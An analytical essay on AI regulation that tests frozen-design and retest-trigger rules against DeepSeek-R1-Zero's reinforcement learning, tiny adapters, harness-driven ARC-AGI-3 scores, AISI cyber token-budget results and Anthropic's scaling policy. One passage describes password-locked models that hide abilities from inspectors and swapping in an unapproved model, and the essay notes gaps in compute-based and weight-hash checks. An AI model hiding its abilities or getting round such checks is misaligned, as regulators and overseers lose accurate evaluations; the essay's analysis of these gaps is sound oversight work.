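*Certified Safe* adapts the FAA's type certification process to the most capable AI models. A hypothetical Federal AI Administration would supervise any model that its developer planned to train with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. No model had reached that threshold when the proposal appeared.

The developer would first tell the agency how much computation it intended to use. Before training, it would submit the architecture, the training data and a forecast of the model's abilities at successive checkpoints. The agency would compare the forecasts with test results during training and could order a pause if the model were far more capable than forecast. Meanwhile, the developer and the agency would agree on a certification basis and a plan of experiments. If the finished model passed, the agency would issue a document stating where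 and how the developer could deploy it, along with instructions for keeping it safe.

The proposal sets different rules for changing a model before and after approval. If a developer fine-tunes its model while the agency is still reviewing it, the developer must repeat a large, representative sample of the tests already completed. Many of these would be automated and cheap to repeat. After release, a developer that wants to fine-tune the model to fix a safety problem only has to notify the agency. The agency would then run a sample of tests "depending on the significance of changes", normally while the public kept using the model.

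That arrangement is sensible for urgent repairs, because a dangerous flaw shouldn't stay open while officials deliberate. But the proposal doesn't define significance, which is the problem the aviation committee was still working on in 2026. It also makes the developer's purpose important. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that a safety update could do harm, either accidentally or deliberately. MCAS is a useful warning, because Boeing added it to make a new aircraft behave like a familiar one.

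The proposal does better with changes outside the model. It regulates the model but not the applications that other companies build on it, which could have left a large gap. To cover this, it requires periodic new evaluations with the best available elicitation, even if the developer has changed nothing. The FAA had no comparable reason to retest a working sensor when MCAS began to depend on it.

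Unlike the aviation reviewers, *Certified Safe* treats the MAX mainly as a case of evasion, in which Boeing obtained an exemption and concealed what it knew about unsafe systems. It has good reason to, since Boeing agreed in 2021 to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a fraud conspiracy charge. But even if the applicant had been honest, the rule would not have covered unchanged sensors. An AI regulator that concentrated on catching dishonest applicants could miss the same kind of gap.

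Other scholars doubt that the aviation or pharmaceutical approach suits AI. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell argue that a simple version would fit badly, partly because it is hard to define the product the government would approve. An aircraft type has drawings and a parts list, whereas a frontier model may reach the public in several versions with different tools and instructions, and any version could change within a week.

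Even with a clear definition, the agency would need to know that a company was running the approved model. *Certified Safe* calls this one of the deep challenges, meaning one that needs much more work before certification can succeed. A company could obtain approval for one model and quietly deploy another. It could also train a model to hide some of its abilities unless the user supplies a password, so that inspectors would see a weaker version of the product. The proposal offers some reassurance that a company would have to train the substitute somewhere, and that large training runs are hard to conceal. This helps against a company that builds a second model from scratch, but much less against one that fine-tunes the approved model, which can take very little computation.

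## DeepSeek-R1-Zero: new abilities from an unchanged architecture

In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, a language model with 671 billion weights. The following month it released DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which has the same architecture and number of weights but is much better at mathematics. DeepSeek made R1-Zero by training V3's base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, further with reinforcement learning.

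A rule that froze only the architecture would have allowed R1-Zero without a new review. A rule that also limited the size of the update might have required one, depending on how it defined size. But researchers have since obtained similar kinds of gains from extremely small updates.

### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

Developers often begin post-training by fine-tuning the base model on worked solutions, but DeepSeek skipped this step for R1-Zero. The company argues in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that human solutions often leave out the checking and second thoughts that help a model reach the right answer, so copying them can hold the model back.

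Training ran for 10,400 steps. At each step the model produced 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. The questions covered mathematics, programming, science and logic, and a computer could check the answers. A mathematical answer earned one point if it matched the reference answer and zero otherwise. The computer checked programs by running a set of tests. The model also earned a reward for separating its reasoning from its final answer. DeepSeek avoided using another neural network to judge answers, because a model can learn to exploit that network's mistakes during a long training run.

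The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each answer with the other answers to the same question. It gives answer *i* a score called its advantage:

*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

where *rᵢ* is the reward for that answer. Suppose the model gives four answers and only one is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58. The algorithm then shifts the weights to make the right answer more probable and the wrong ones less so. If three of the four answers had been right, each right one would have received only +0.58, so a rare success has more influence than a common one.

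If all four answers are wrong, they all get the same reward, and the model learns nothing from the question. The model has to succeed occasionally before the algorithm has anything to reinforce. A model that succeeds once in 100 attempts has about a 15 percent chance of producing at least one right answer in a group of 16. If it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, the chance is below 2 percent.

During training, R1-Zero's reasoning grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. DeepSeek counted words such as "mistake", "verify" and "check" in the answers and found five to seven times as many as at the start. The word "wait", which the model used when rechecking a step, hardly appeared early in training but became common after step 8,000. DeepSeek had not programmed this habit or given the model examples of it during reinforcement learning. In its first account of the training, DeepSeek called one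 such passage an "aha moment". According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the team cut back on such descriptions after peer review.

### What the training changed

DeepSeek tracked R1-Zero's progress on AIME 2024, 30 difficult problems from an American high school competition. In the January 2025 preprint, the model's average score on a single attempt rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent. Nature published a revised version that September as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues), in which R1-Zero scored 77.9 percent, according to Nature Asia. At that score, the model solved about 23 of the 30 problems, up from about 5.

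Part of the improvement came from letting the model write more. Scores jumped when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer at step 8,200. When DeepSeek had the preprint's version answer each question 64 times and took the most common answer, its score also rose, from 71.0 to 86.7 percent, with no change to the weights.

Some of the AIME problems may have appeared in the pre-training data, which ran to July 2024. DeepSeek removed text that matched test questions but admits that its filter could not catch paraphrases. Such overlap probably doesn't explain much of the result, because R1-Zero also scored 88.1 percent on a Chinese mathematics olympiad held after the cut-off.

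The starting score of 15.6 percent is a weak baseline because the base model had not been trained to answer questions. The finished DeepSeek-V3, which came from the same base model and had been through ordinary post-training, scored 39.2 percent. It is a fairer baseline for a frozen-design rule, since an evaluator would normally test the model that customers use. The scores below, in percent, come from *DeepSeek-R1*.

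| Test | What it measures | DeepSeek-V3 | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 39.2 | 77.9 |
| CNMO 2024 | Chinese olympiad mathematics | 43.2 | 88.1 |
| GPQA Diamond | Doctoral-level science questions | 59.1 | 75.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming puzzles | 36.2 | 50.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs to real software | 42.0 | 43.2 |
| Aider-Polyglot | Edits to existing code | 49.6 | 12.2 |
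| IF-Eval | Following instructions about format | 86.1 | 46.6 |

The two models share an architecture and a pre-training run, yet R1-Zero scores twice as high on mathematics and about half as high on following format instructions. Its low scores probably understate its abilities, since it tended to mix languages and write untidily. An inspector who saw only the average of these seven tests, which rose from 51 to 56, might approve the update.

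### What the training cost

The reinforcement learning used 512 Nvidia H800 chips for about 198 hours, or 101,000 GPU hours. DeepSeek puts the cost at $202,000, assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU hour. This figure excludes earlier experiments on a smaller model.

Pre-training took far more computation than reinforcement learning. DeepSeek trained V3-Base on 14.8 trillion tokens, and the model uses 37 billion of its weights for each token. A common rule of thumb is six arithmetic operations per active weight per token, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. If each GPU performed 300 to 400 trillion operations a second, pre-training took between 2.3 and 3 million GPU hours. On that estimate, reinforcement learning added around 4 percent to the pre-training compute, well below the one-third threshold in the EU's guidance on modified models.

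Percentages of computation are a poor guide to what an update achieves. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a better measure, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the amount by which a developer would have to multiply the original training computation to get the same improvement without the update. If *P*(*C*) is a model's score after training with computation *C*, and *P*⁺(*C*) is its score once the developer has also improved it in some other way, then the compute-equivalent gain is the number *g* for which

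*P*(*g* × *C*) = *P*⁺(*C*)

If a model's score rises by 10 points every time its developer doubles the training computation, an update that needs little computation and adds 30 points gives the same gain as three doublings, so *g* is 2³, or 8.

Davidson and colleagues reviewed published results on tool use, prompting, scaffolding, choosing among several answers, and generating better training data. Most of these techniques improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and some more than a twentyfold increase would have. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1 percent of the original training computation. These are estimates from 2023, before developers routinely trained models to reason at length, and the team ran no experiments of its own. They still show why a limit on update computation is weak, since a developer could keep an update under 1 percent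 and release a model that performs as if it had received five times the training.

A gain like R1-Zero's is hard to express as an equivalent amount of extra pre-training. That would require knowing how V3-Base's AIME score would rise with more pre-training alone, and the score might level off well below 77.9 percent.

Developers may devote a larger share of their computation to reinforcement learning in the future. DeepSeek said it had done little of this training on software engineering because software tests are slow, and it expected better results once it did more. A limit on the computation used for updates would restrict such long runs more than it would have restricted R1-Zero. But outsiders can track the share only if companies publish it. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face who reviewed the Nature paper, told Scientific American that without such disclosure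 it is "very hard to evaluate" whether these systems pose risks.

A limit on computation also fails to cover abilities that one model learns from another, because such learning takes little computation. DeepSeek used R1-Zero's answers to prepare thousands of readable worked solutions, and fine-tuned V3-Base on them as the first stage in making its successor, R1. The checkpoint from this stage already scored 59.0 percent on AIME. The company later fine-tuned smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning examples, and one with 32 billion weights reached 72.6 percent. Copying R1 this way worked better than running reinforcement learning directly on the small model. So only the first developer has to do the long training run, and the copies would qualify as minor updates under a rule that counts each model's own computation.

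### Whether a smaller update would limit the gain

Rule-writers could limit how much of the model an update changes, whatever the computation behind it. The adapters described in the first section are a good test of this idea. The most common kind uses low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Suppose one part of a model stores its weights in a table *W* with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which makes almost 17 million numbers. LoRA leaves *W* alone and trains a single column of numbers, *B*, and a single row, *A*. Multiplying them produces a full-sized table, which the system adds to the original:

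*W′* = *W* + *γBA*

Here *γ* is a fixed scaling factor. The developer has trained 8,192 numbers instead of 17 million. This smallest version is called "rank 1", and higher ranks use more rows and columns.

*LoRA Without Regret*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in 2025, compared such adapters with ordinary fine-tuning. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, on two collections of mathematics problems. A rank-1 adapter with about 3 million numbers, or 0.04 percent of the model's size, reached the same peak accuracy as training all the weights, as far as the noisy results could show. The results were much the same for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on a larger and harder set of problems. In that experiment the researchers limited answers to 8,192 tokens, which held down performance, so it is weaker evidence about models that reason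 at great length.

Thinking Machines had expected this result. When a model learns from a worked solution, every word contains information. In reinforcement learning, the reward shows little more than whether the answer was right, which is about one bit. The experiment on Llama used around 10,000 problems with 32 answers each, so the model had at most 320,000 bits to learn, and the adapter had ten times as many parameters. By the same count, R1-Zero's training supplied 5.3 million bits. The researchers predicted that an adapter could reproduce R1-Zero too, though they did not try it.

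Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) went much further in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They designed an adapter in which a few trained numbers each shift many weights at once in a direction fixed in advance. They then used reinforcement learning to train 13 of these numbers, 26 bytes in total, for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 7.6 billion weights.

| Numbers trained | AIME 2024 (percent) | Average of six mathematics tests (percent) |
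|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3 | 40.3 |
| 13 | 16.0 | 50.1 |
| 196 | 16.7 | 53.2 |
| All 7.6 billion | 20.0 | 55.2 |

Training just thirteen numbers produced about two-thirds of the average gain from training every weight. The paper's most prominent result is less certain. The adapted model scored 91 percent on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, but the original model's score is 76 percent in the text and 88.2 percent in the main results table. The improvement was therefore either 15 points or less than 4.

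Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and barely improved with fewer than five. Qwen's pre-training data may have included similar problems, leaving less for the adapter to add. All the tests were in mathematics. When Morris and colleagues trained on worked solutions instead of rewards, they needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger. A size limit might therefore hold back a developer who wants to add a large body of facts. It would do little to limit reinforcement learning, especially in larger models, which needed fewer trained numbers to approach their best performance.

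A regulator could instead limit the total distance the weights move. This measure would count the changes made by the 13 dials, which affect weights almost everywhere in the model. But a change of a given size can have almost no effect in one direction and a large effect in another, and training searches for the directions that help most. In the formula from the first section, *C(d₀)* + *L* × *e*, the regulator would have to set *L* by the most effective change that anyone could find, and nobody knows how to calculate that for a large model.

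The limit could instead apply to the model's output. GRPO includes a similar penalty, which grows as the model's word probabilities move away from those of a reference copy. DeepSeek periodically replaced the reference copy with the latest version of the model, because a model may have to move far from its starting point over thousands of steps. Its published settings for a smaller model trained by the same method replace the copy every 400 steps. DeepSeek had good engineering reasons for this, but a frozen-design rule that worked the same way would measure change from a moving baseline.

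### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or brings them out

Thirteen numbers can't contain much mathematics, so Morris and colleagues suggest that the model may already have the knowledge and need only a change of style, such as writing longer answers. They also cite an experiment in which reinforcement learning with a single training problem worked under certain settings.

DeepSeek explains its result similarly. V3-Base was trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, along with web pages that contained answers from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek believes the base model could therefore already produce plausible solutions, and that reinforcement learning selected the good ones.

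The best-known argument for this position is *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), by Yue and colleagues. They measured coverage, the share of problems a model solves at least once in many attempts. Coverage can fall while average accuracy rises. Suppose a base model solves problem A on 20 percent of its attempts and problem B on 2 percent, and that after training it solves A on 90 percent and B never. Its average accuracy has risen from 11 to 45 percent. But with 200 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only A.

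Yue and colleagues found that the range of problems a model could solve often narrowed as reinforcement learning went on. They also measured how likely the base models were to generate the trained models' reasoning, and concluded that the base models could already have produced it. Six popular training algorithms gave similar results. Training a model on a stronger model's answers, however, could give it new ways of reasoning.

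A model with hundreds of attempts will sometimes be right by luck, so coverage can overstate the base model's ability. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one at least once in 256 attempts about 23 percent of the time. The check on the reasoning itself partly answers this objection, because it examines how the trained model reached its answer, not just whether the base model could produce the same number.

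The 2025 Nvidia paper *ProRL* (short for prolonged reinforcement learning) argues the opposite, that with long enough training on varied tasks, a model can learn to solve problems its base model fails no matter how many times it tries. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar claim in its title for training with a curriculum, which normally moves from easier problems to harder ones.

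Evidence for that side has to come from problems that the base model never solves. It is hard to show that a model never solves a problem, because one that fails 256 times in a row could still have a success rate of about 1 percent. A language model also gives almost every possible sentence some probability. Whether an ability is "already present" therefore depends partly on how many attempts one allows.

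Both sides could be right about the same model if it is trained on a curriculum. If a problem requires two skills, and the base model manages each 3 percent of the time, it will solve the whole problem about once in 1,100 attempts. A group of 16 answers will almost never include a success to reinforce. But if the developer first trains each skill on easier problems until the model manages it 90 percent of the time, the model will solve the combined problem on 81 percent of attempts. Each stage of training only strengthens something the model could already do occasionally, yet the finished model usually solves a problem that the original almost never solved.

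### What tests on the old version could foresee

If reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities a model already has, evaluators could in principle predict the gain by having the existing version try each task many times and checking for any success. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one, they need about 3/*p* attempts, where *p* is the success rate. That is about 300 attempts for a success rate of 1 percent and 3 million for a rate of one in a million.

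This approach suits competition mathematics, where a computer can mark answers very cheaply. It would probably have given a useful warning in R1-Zero's case, since V3-Base already solved some AIME problems on a typical attempt. The approach is much less practical when an expert needs a day to judge each result.

Long tasks are harder still, because success rates multiply from step to step, as in the 50-step example in the section on the 737 MAX. A model that succeeds at each of ten steps 20 percent of the time will finish about once in ten million attempts, but at 90 percent per step it will finish 35 percent of the time. No practical number of attempts at the whole task would reveal this in advance. Evaluators would have to test the steps separately, which requires knowing what the steps are.

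Evaluators could also run the reinforcement learning themselves and test the result, much as OpenAI later fine-tuned gpt-oss before release. A run on the scale of R1-Zero would cost a large developer very little, and adapters can make smaller experiments cheaper. *Tina*, a paper on very small reasoning models, combined LoRA with reinforcement learning on a model of 1.5 billion weights and improved its reasoning performance by more than 20 percent, at a tiny fraction of the usual cost. But evaluators can only use the training methods they know about. Testing a model in 2023 with that year's methods would probably have underestimated what it could do after the kind of training DeepSeek described in 2025.

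Tests on the old version are least useful when the new ability comes from outside it. Yue and colleagues concluded that a model can gain new ways of reasoning from a stronger teacher, and DeepSeek's smaller models improved greatly after training on R1's outputs. In 2024, an evaluator could have run one of these models thousands of times on every problem without learning how it would perform after that training, because R1 did not yet exist.

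## GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3: different scores from the same weights

A stricter rule could prevent gains like R1-Zero's by freezing the weights. The developer would need a new review before training the model further or attaching a trained add-on. Inspectors with access to the weight file could check compliance by comparing hashes. But in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 with the same weights, and the difference came from the harness, the software around the model.

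ARC-AGI-3 is a test consisting of simple video games made by the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit. According to the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move, but gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal. The foundation tests commercial models on 55 unpublished games. It scores each completed level by dividing the number of actions a typical successful human needed by the number the model used, and squaring the result. A model that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 therefore earns 1 percent. People can solve every game, but the best AI model scored only 0.5 percent when the test came out in March 2026.

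### Two harnesses, two scores

On the day OpenAI launched Astra, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported best scores of 62.7 percent with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9 percent with its Provider Adapter harness, which is unrelated to the small trained adapters described earlier. The foundation ran each harness at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

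| Reasoning effort | Standard score (percent) | Provider Adapter score (percent) | Gap (points) | Standard cost (thousands of dollars) | Provider Adapter cost (thousands of dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 | 35.9 | 26 | 17 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | 39.1 | 37 | 18 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 45.1 | 41 | 19 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 59.8 | 48 | 19 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 80.5 | 38 | 21 |
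| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | 61.5 | 50 | 23 |

The 37-point gap is between the two best scores, which come from different effort levels. At "high" effort in both harnesses, the gap is 45 points. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored far higher in the Provider Adapter than it did at any effort level in the Standard harness, and at lower cost.

The main difference is memory. In the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning from one action to the next and uses compaction, which replaces a long record with a shorter version.

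*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) had already described the effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it produced about one-sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI benefits from a higher score, but the foundation's own tests of Astra later showed a large gain from the same two features.

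ARC Prize treats Astra's 62.7 percent as the like-for-like figure because the Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent on the unpublished games without the special settings, so the fair comparison is between 7.8 and 62.7 percent. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the site's own launch coverage compared Sol's 7.8 percent with Astra's 99.9, which mixes the effect of a better model with that of a better harness. ARC Prize now reports the two conditions separately.

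### What the gap means for a frozen-weights rule

Suppose a regulator had tested Astra in the Standard harness, recorded a score of 62.7 percent and frozen only the weights. A customer could then have turned on two documented harness settings and scored almost 100 percent without breaking the rule, because the rule would not have covered the harness.

Astra arguably had the ability to solve the games all along, and its score with the Standard harness understated that ability. The Provider Adapter contains no hints about the games, and OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available. These are good reasons to treat 99.9 percent as the better estimate of Astra's capability. They don't help the frozen-weights rule much, though, because the regulator would still need to know before approval which harness would bring out the model's best performance.

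The scores also depend on how efficiently a model plays, so they are not percentages of games solved. A model that finished every level but needed 26 percent more actions than a person would score about 63 percent. Inefficient play probably explains only part of the gap here, though. The foundation counted 167 combinations of game and effort level, including public games, that Astra solved in both harnesses. The unpublished games alone make 330 combinations, and the Provider Adapter runs finished nearly all of them, so the Standard runs seem to have finished only about half at most.

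Each score comes from a single run, and the Standard harness produced a lower score at "low" effort than at "none", so the individual scores are somewhat uncertain. A difference of more than 35 points at every effort level is much less likely to be due to chance.

Some harnesses help with only a narrow set of tasks. Before the launch of ARC-AGI-3, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses using three of the public games, then tried them on other games. One raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a variant of one game from 0 to 97.1 percent but left it at 0 on another. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepts general settings open to all customers but rejects harnesses built for the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. That distinction makes sense for a test of general intelligence, but a safety regulator can't exclude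 specialised harnesses so easily, because someone who wants a model to do one harmful thing can build a harness for it.

### Larger token budgets in cyber tests

Puzzle-game scores are weak evidence of dangerous abilities, but the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has found a similar effect in cybersecurity. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and its partner Irregular gave models much larger token budgets than evaluators normally allow. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt and used compaction to keep long attempts going. Models solved about 8 percent of the tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

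Success rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. If each doubling adds 5 points, for example, going from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens adds about 22 points. Even with the larger budget, an attempt cost only about $10 on average and always less than $60.

The institute also measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes 80 percent of the time. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that one recent model's horizon on cyber tasks grew from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours when the token budget rose from 2.5 million to 50 million. For the most advanced models, the estimate rose from about 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is less certain because the longest task described in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* takes 12 hours.

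A longer test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, each with up to 100 million tokens, and averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16. No model finished with a budget below 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped every attempt at 10 million would have concluded that no model could complete the simulation.

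These networks were easier targets than many real ones. They had no active defenders, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI also gave the models network access at the start.

Extra tokens don't help with every kind of task. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on five other benchmarks in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, increasing the tokens from 1 million to 10 million added about 12 points on average, though the test used only 12 problems. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, increasing them from 16,000 to 10 million added 0.3 points.

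The weights still matter. Newer models generally gained more from large budgets, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest model McFadyen and colleagues compared on The Last Ones, stopped improving within the tested range of budgets. A frozen-weights rule would therefore restrain a weak model fairly well, but it would offer much less protection when the approved model is already good at using a large budget.

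### How a frozen model can do more

A larger token budget lets a model work for longer, trying approaches and correcting errors. Each additional token uses more computation but doesn't change the weights. AISI found that tasks that take people longer also require more tokens, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long one, so a small token budget cuts off the longest tasks first.

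Models don't always do better when they work longer. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) found that performance often levelled off or fell as the record of a task grew, partly because models abandoned answers they had previously got right. The models it tested were mostly older than AISI's newest ones. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found that all four systems it tested kept improving from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, although the gain from each tenfold increase eventually shrank.

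External memory makes long attempts more practical. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so the harness stores notes or summaries and returns them when the model needs them. In ARC-AGI-3, Astra wrote short, code-like notes to itself about object positions, the rules and its unfinished plans.

Tools let the model use ordinary software for some of the work. In a separate ARC Prize experiment, a harness called PRO-LONG let Astra write and run programs. For a maze game with moving guards, it wrote one program to find routes and another to predict the guards' movements, then compared its predictions with what happened. ARC Prize describes such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

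The harness can also run several attempts and keep the best. If a model succeeds in 20 percent of attempts, and ten attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

or about 89 percent. The user gets the full benefit only if someone, or some program, can recognise the successful attempt. If the harness picks one of the ten at random, the success rate stays at 20 percent.

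A correct answer is easy to recognize when a program passes a reliable test or a game ends in a win, but it is often harder. Li and colleagues found that giving models four attempts instead of one made at least one success about half again as likely on average, yet the models often failed to choose the right answer. Feedback can also improve later attempts. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, McFadyen and colleagues found that answering repeatedly raised scores by 25 points when the models were told whether each answer was right, and by 9 points when they weren't.

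Attempts by the same model usually aren't independent, because they share its gaps in knowledge and its bad habits. Suppose the 20 percent average comes from a model that succeeds 40 percent of the time on half the tasks and never on the rest. Ten attempts per task will solve almost all of the easier half and none of the harder half, or about 50 percent overall. If the model instead always solves one-fifth of the tasks and never solves the others, ten attempts are no better than one. An evaluator who knows only the average success rate can't tell which case applies.

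### Freezing the harness and the budget as well

A rule could freeze the whole system by listing the harness, the tools, the memory settings, the token budget and the number of attempts alongside the weights. This could work for a self-contained product whose developer runs every part of it. The developer would have to submit many more changes for review, including some that look trivial, but the two settings in ARC-AGI-3 show why a regulator might want to see them.

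Compliance would be harder to check, because a hash of the weights doesn't cover the rest of the system. *ARC-AGI-3* notes that a model could be using its own tools behind a company's programming interface, where outside testers can't see them. The foundation also can't read the private reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves. An inspector would need access to the developer's own systems, not just the service that customers use.

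The larger difficulty is that the developer often doesn't control the whole system. OpenAI said it would offer Astra through its own programming interface and Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services. Customers can connect the model to software they write. OpenAI controls the weights and the features of its interface, and can set usage limits. The customer decides which tools to connect, what to store, how many attempts to run and which result to keep.

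Outside companies can also make large improvements by building their own harnesses. TNW reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2 percent on ARC-AGI-3 to clearing every level with a harness built by Nvidia. A promise by Anthropic to freeze both Opus 5 and its own harness wouldn't have covered Nvidia's harness.

A developer could limit the budget for each session, but a customer could save a summary and continue in a new one. If each session allowed one attempt, a customer could still make ten attempts in ten sessions, for about $100 at AISI's average cost. A limit on each customer's total use would be stronger, if the developer could detect people with several accounts, but it would also restrict companies that need many tokens for harmless work. The regulator could instead require customers to use approved harnesses, but it would have to supervise every business that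 builds on the model. Once a developer has published the weights for download, it can't enforce a budget.

Evaluators can partly compensate by testing the frozen model at several budgets, as AISI now does, and checking whether its performance has levelled off. If it has, a customer with a similar harness probably can't gain much by raising the budget. But McFadyen and colleagues found that all ten models were still improving on AISI's shorter cyber tasks when they reached the 50-million-token limit.

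## Anthropic's retest triggers and those of other developers

Developers change their models too often to repeat every safety test each time, so they need a way to decide when to run a full evaluation. A retest trigger is a stated amount of change, or a stated period, after which the developer must evaluate the model again, relying on the old results until then. Retest triggers closely resemble frozen-design rules, although developers usually measure change by test scores or elapsed months rather than by the design itself.

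Anthropic published an unusually exact trigger for retesting its models and later dropped it. Its policy shows how such a rule works and why a company might abandon one.

### When a model was "notably more capable"

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks from its models. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) applied from May 2025 until the company rewrote the policy in February 2026. It listed capability thresholds, such as the ability to give people with basic technical training significant help in making biological weapons. A model that reached a threshold needed stronger safeguards.

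Anthropic checked its models in two steps. A preliminary assessment compared a new or updated model with the last one that had undergone a comprehensive assessment. If the model was "notably more capable", it needed a comprehensive assessment of its own. Otherwise, the policy required no further testing. Either of two findings was enough:

- The model's performance on automated tests in risky subjects had improved by at least 4x in effective compute.
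- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and better elicitation methods had accumulated.

The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, could also order a comprehensive assessment without either finding.

A comprehensive assessment required Anthropic to work out how people might misuse the model and to test a version without the safety training that could hide its abilities. Testers had to consider the tools, fine-tuning and expert prompts that a realistic attacker might use, and forecast how much the model's results might improve before the next round. Anthropic aimed to finish within about a month. If it could not show that the model was well below a threshold, it would treat the threshold as crossed.

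Effective compute is training computation adjusted for better methods. Anthropic defined it much like the compute-equivalent gain that Davidson and colleagues proposed. An increase of *K* meant that the new model performed as if the developer had trained the baseline model with *K* times the computation. For example, a developer might double its training computation and also find a method that needs only half the computation for the same result. The new model would then perform as if the baseline model had been trained with four times the computation, so *K* would be 4 and the trigger would fire, even though the actual computation only doubled.

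The developer estimates *K* from the trend in earlier results, which makes it uncertain but avoids having to train the old recipe at four times the scale. Anthropic called the measurement an open research question and said it might replace the metric.

The definition also covered only improvements in the pre-trained model. Anthropic had no good way to measure the gains from fine-tuning, better prompts and better harnesses, so it used elapsed time instead. DeepSeek-R1-Zero shows the weakness of that substitute. It came from the same pre-trained model as DeepSeek-V3, so *K* would have been 1, and the reinforcement learning that doubled V3's mathematics scores took about eight days. Under a rule like Anthropic's, a developer could have done the same a week after a comprehensive assessment, and neither numerical test would have required another assessment for months. The Responsible Scaling Officer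 could still have intervened. The earlier assessment should also have left some room for foreseeable improvements, including changes that customers made through Anthropic's own fine-tuning service, but Anthropic admitted that these effects were very difficult to estimate.

### The 2023 version and its buffer

The first version of the policy, from September 2023, set the interval at three months. It also called for a sixfold buffer between the models Anthropic tested and the capability level that would require stronger safeguards. In October 2024, Anthropic extended the interval to six months and dropped the numerical buffer.

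A longer interval between tests requires a larger buffer. In a footnote to version 2.2, Anthropic informally estimated that improvements after pre-training were worth a factor of 3 a year in effective compute, or about 1.3 in three months and 1.7 in six. Suppose a model had exactly the sixfold buffer when Anthropic tested it. Before the next test, pre-training could multiply effective compute by just under 4, and three months of later improvements could multiply it by another 1.3. The total increase would be about 5.3x, which is inside the buffer. With a six-month interval, it would be about 6.9x, which is outside the buffer.

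These are average rates. A single technique of the kind Davidson and colleagues reviewed could use up most of the buffer in a week.

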